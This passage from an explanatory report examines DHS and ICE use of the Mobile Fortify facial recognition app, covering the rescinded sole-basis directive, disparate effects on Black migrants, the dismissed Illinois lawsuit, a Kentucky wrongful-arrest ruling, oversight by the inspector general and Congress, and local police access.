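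### The rule against relying on a match alone

DHS used to have a written policy on facial recognition, Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023. It prohibited staff from using the technology as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. It also required bias testing, reviews by the department's privacy and civil rights offices, and a chance for citizens to opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement.

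The directive is almost certainly no longer in force. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS rescinded it on or before 14 February 2025, about three months before ICE began using Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* reports that DHS removed the directive from its website. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reviewed records and found that DHS approved the app after dropping its department-wide limits on facial recognition. DHS made the change so quietly that civil liberties groups were still asking in November 2025 whether the directive applied.

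The old rules might have made less difference than critics suggest. The agents in Oregon gave three reasons for detaining the woman, so the match wasn't their sole basis. An agent can nearly always add something to a match, such as the person's language or location. A stronger rule would require evidence that independently supports the identification. Speaking Spanish wouldn't count, because it isn't evidence that the woman was Maria.

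The right to opt out wouldn't have helped Gutierrez or the teenager in Aurora either, since agents would have described those scans as law enforcement. The loss of the requirements for testing and outside review probably matters more. Under the directive, the department's civil rights office would have had to review the app, and somebody there might have asked what agents should do when two scans give different results.

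OMB still requires human oversight of high-impact AI. The department's general AI directive, which it revised in September 2026, is also relevant to whether a "sole basis" rule remains, though the Chief AI Officer can waive the directive's requirements.

### How DHS defends the app

DHS has said little in public to defend Mobile Fortify. In October 2025, after CBP had confirmed that agents were using the app, DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods." Three months later, it described the app in the inventory. When Illinois and Minnesota sued over immigration enforcement in their states, Assistant Secretary Tricia McLaughlin called the lawsuits "baseless", Smart Cities Dive reported. She was referring to the lawsuits as a whole, and facial recognition was a small part of them.

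The best argument for the app, given in the privacy analysis, is that agents sometimes need to identify a person who has no documents or gives a false name, and may otherwise have to hold that person for hours while someone searches the records by hand. A quick, accurate scan can shorten a wrongful detention, as it may have done for Gutierrez.

That benefit depends on why agents stopped the person. Gutierrez needed the app to prove his citizenship only because agents had handcuffed him. DHS could show that the app shortens detentions by publishing how long agents hold people with and without a scan, and how many people they release because of a scan.

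### Unequal effects

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the technology harms Black migrants because it is less accurate for people with darker skin and agents are more likely to use it on them. They discuss the operation in Minneapolis, where the city estimates that federal agents made 4,000 arrests. They also draw on a submission by the Black Alliance for Just Immigration and two law school clinics to a United Nations expert on racism.

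Their evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks. The 2018 study they link to tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, a different task from matching faces. They also write that developers train facial recognition on datasets in which more than 80% of the faces are light-skinned, but that doesn't show what data NEC used. Research on face matching has also found racial gaps in accuracy, but their size varies greatly between algorithms, so general findings don't establish the size of any gap in Mobile Fortify.

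The argument about exposure is stronger, because it would hold even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Suppose agents scan 1,000 of every 100,000 people in one group and 5,000 of every 100,000 in another. With a false match rate of 0.2% for both, the first group gets two false matches per 100,000 people and the second gets ten. If the rate is twice as high for the second group, that group gets 20. In this hypothetical example, making the software equally accurate for both groups would remove only part of the difference.

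Gurmu and colleagues also point out that the harm can extend to people agents aren't looking for. If agents go to a place because they assume immigrants gather there, they may scan family members and neighbors. DHS keeps those scans too, so someone can end up with a record because of where they shop.

To measure unequal effects, a researcher would need:

- the number of scans by race, sex and age, along with where agents made them;
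- the true identity of a sample of the people scanned, established without the app;
- error rates for each group, using agents' phones and the threshold CBP actually uses;
- what agents did after each result, including how long they held people whom the app misidentified.

Recording the race of everyone agents scan would show the racial breakdown, but it would mean collecting still more personal data. An auditor could instead label a random sample of stored photos by race and publish only the totals. Error rates are easier to measure because CBP could run a test with volunteers. As far as the public record shows, DHS has published none of these figures for Mobile Fortify.

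Gurmu and colleagues argue that an international convention against racial discrimination requires the United States to examine the effects of such technology, not just the intent behind it. The US has ratified the convention, but on terms that generally prevent people from enforcing it directly in American courts, so a person the app misidentifies would need to rely on the Constitution or a federal statute.

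### The lawsuits

Illinois and Chicago brought the broadest challenge. They argued that DHS had no legal authority to use the app as it did, had acted arbitrarily, and had interfered with the state's power to protect its residents' privacy. Illinois law is unusually protective of privacy. The plaintiffs say that without a warrant, the government can compel someone to give biometric information only with a grand jury subpoena and some individual suspicion. According to Biometric Update, they also argue that federal law allows DHS to collect biometrics inside the country only after it has started deportation proceedings.

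On 30 November 2026, District Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding these questions, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown the kind of injury that would give them standing to sue. By the time they filed in January, many agents had left Illinois, and only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct" remained (opinion quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). Ellis added that she "does not condone" the government's actions.

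The dismissal was without prejudice, so Illinois and Chicago can file a new version of the lawsuit by 1 February 2027. Ellis advised them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that DHS is actively enforcing when they file. She also cited an appeals court decision against her earlier order limiting agents' use of force, which made it doubtful that the state and city could get a similar one, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

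A narrower case about Mobile Fortify might do better, because DHS still uses the app and holds scans of Illinois residents. But the plaintiffs would have to show that this injures the state or the city, not just the people in the photos. A person like Gutierrez could more easily show an injury, though he might have trouble proving that agents were likely to scan him again.

The case may also produce useful records. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows months of disputes over evidence. The judge gave the plaintiffs access, under a protective order, to material from a related case, but much of it is confidential for now.

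Observers in the Maine case are suing on behalf of a larger group. In July 2026, plaintiffs in a separate case alleged, in a complaint published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that DHS had adopted a secret "Protester Surveillance Policy" in response to people who recorded its agents. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on the app itself. *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes the civil rights group's own suit for records on how ICE uses the app. Winning that suit wouldn't restrict the app, but it could produce training materials or error reports that would help in the other cases.

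### Why the Kentucky ruling doesn't settle immigration stops

Critics of Mobile Fortify are likely to cite a November 2026 ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky. A detective in Florence had identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a check fraud suspect, allegedly based on a face match alone. Police arrested and jailed him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the check.

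Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing.

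The reasoning is relevant to ICE because an immigration arrest also requires probable cause. If a face match alone can't provide it for check fraud, it probably can't for an immigration violation either. But several differences limit how far the ruling applies to Mobile Fortify.

The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he hasn't found that the detective did what Osorio alleges. Courts in other states don't have to follow a Kentucky trial judge's ruling. Osorio is suing a city detective, and it is much harder to win damages from federal agents for violating the Constitution.

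The larger difference is that agents often use Mobile Fortify during a stop, before any arrest. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. A ruling about arrests doesn't determine whether agents may scan the face of someone they have lawfully stopped. A stop made without a lawful reason is unlawful regardless of the app's result.

Judges also have less chance to catch a bad match in an immigration case. Meredith thought there was "good reason" to believe that a court wouldn't have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. ICE officers, however, can sign their own administrative warrants. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS told agents to carry blank forms and fill them in during arrests. DHS has said publicly that it needs only reasonable suspicion to make an arrest, although a federal judge in Washington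 found in December 2025 that arrests on this basis violated the law. An agent who follows the lower standard might treat a "possible match" as enough for an arrest.

The word "uncorroborated" could allow the kind of reasoning the agents used in Oregon. A court would still have to decide whether speaking Spanish and standing near suspected noncitizens corroborates a match that may be to the wrong person.

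### The inspector general and Congress

The DHS inspector general announced eight reviews of immigration enforcement on 5 February 2026, a week after two senators asked for an investigation of the department's technology purchases. One review covers how DHS manages biometrics and personal information. Others cover CBP's enforcement inside the country and what DHS does to avoid arresting US citizens. The announcement gave no completion dates, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

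In March, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari told Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work, and cited problems in ten investigations. He wrote that DHS had cut off access to several databases, including ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. That could hinder a review of Mobile Fortify, because auditors would want to compare scans with ICE's arrest records. The department's general counsel had told Cuffari that any such complaint to Congress would be in "bad faith". A Senate committee said it was investigating.

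In April the inspector general paused about 85% of audits and reviews because of the partial government shutdown. The office announced two new reviews in June, on deaths in detention and the use of force, so at least some work had resumed. It does not appear to have published findings on Mobile Fortify.

In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE in a letter to stop using the app. They warned that it could misidentify people of color and discourage free speech, and asked what policies governed its use. The inventory named the supplier of the matching software, which critics had asked about, but gave few answers to their other questions. In early 2026, Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition, but it does not appear to have advanced.

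States can regulate their own police more easily than they can regulate federal agents. ID Tech reported that a New Jersey committee has approved a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. The bill would cover cases like Osorio's but probably not an ICE agent's scan on a street in Newark.

### Face scanning by local police

Some local police can enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements with ICE. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app for them called Mobile Identify. An officer scans a person's face, and the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

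The document that 404 Media obtained in June 2026 describes the ICE Task Force Module, which works much like Mobile Fortify. CBP developed both, so they may be one product under two names. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Biometric Update thought the module was probably Mobile Fortify itself.

ICE's plan could give more than 1,200 local departments in 32 states access to the app, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Some local police already had access by 19 June, NPR reported, but the number who do is unknown. Departments in some places can't take part. Illinois, for example, bars its police from enforcing civil immigration law, and Chicago has a similar rule for city employees.

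If local police used the app, people could encounter it outside immigration enforcement, such as at traffic stops, after car accidents, or when they call for help. Someone might hesitate to report a burglary if they thought the officer would scan their face. Wessler called the DHS document "embarrassingly cursory". He told 404 Media that the app would undermine community safety and push police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make.

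DHS could reply that a plain instruction simplifies the officer's decision, though it also makes a false match harder to notice. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists several open questions, including how ICE would train local officers, whether anyone could audit their scans, and how a person could challenge a mistake. A department considering the app could ask ICE for written answers before signing up and require its officers to record every scan, the result and what they did next.
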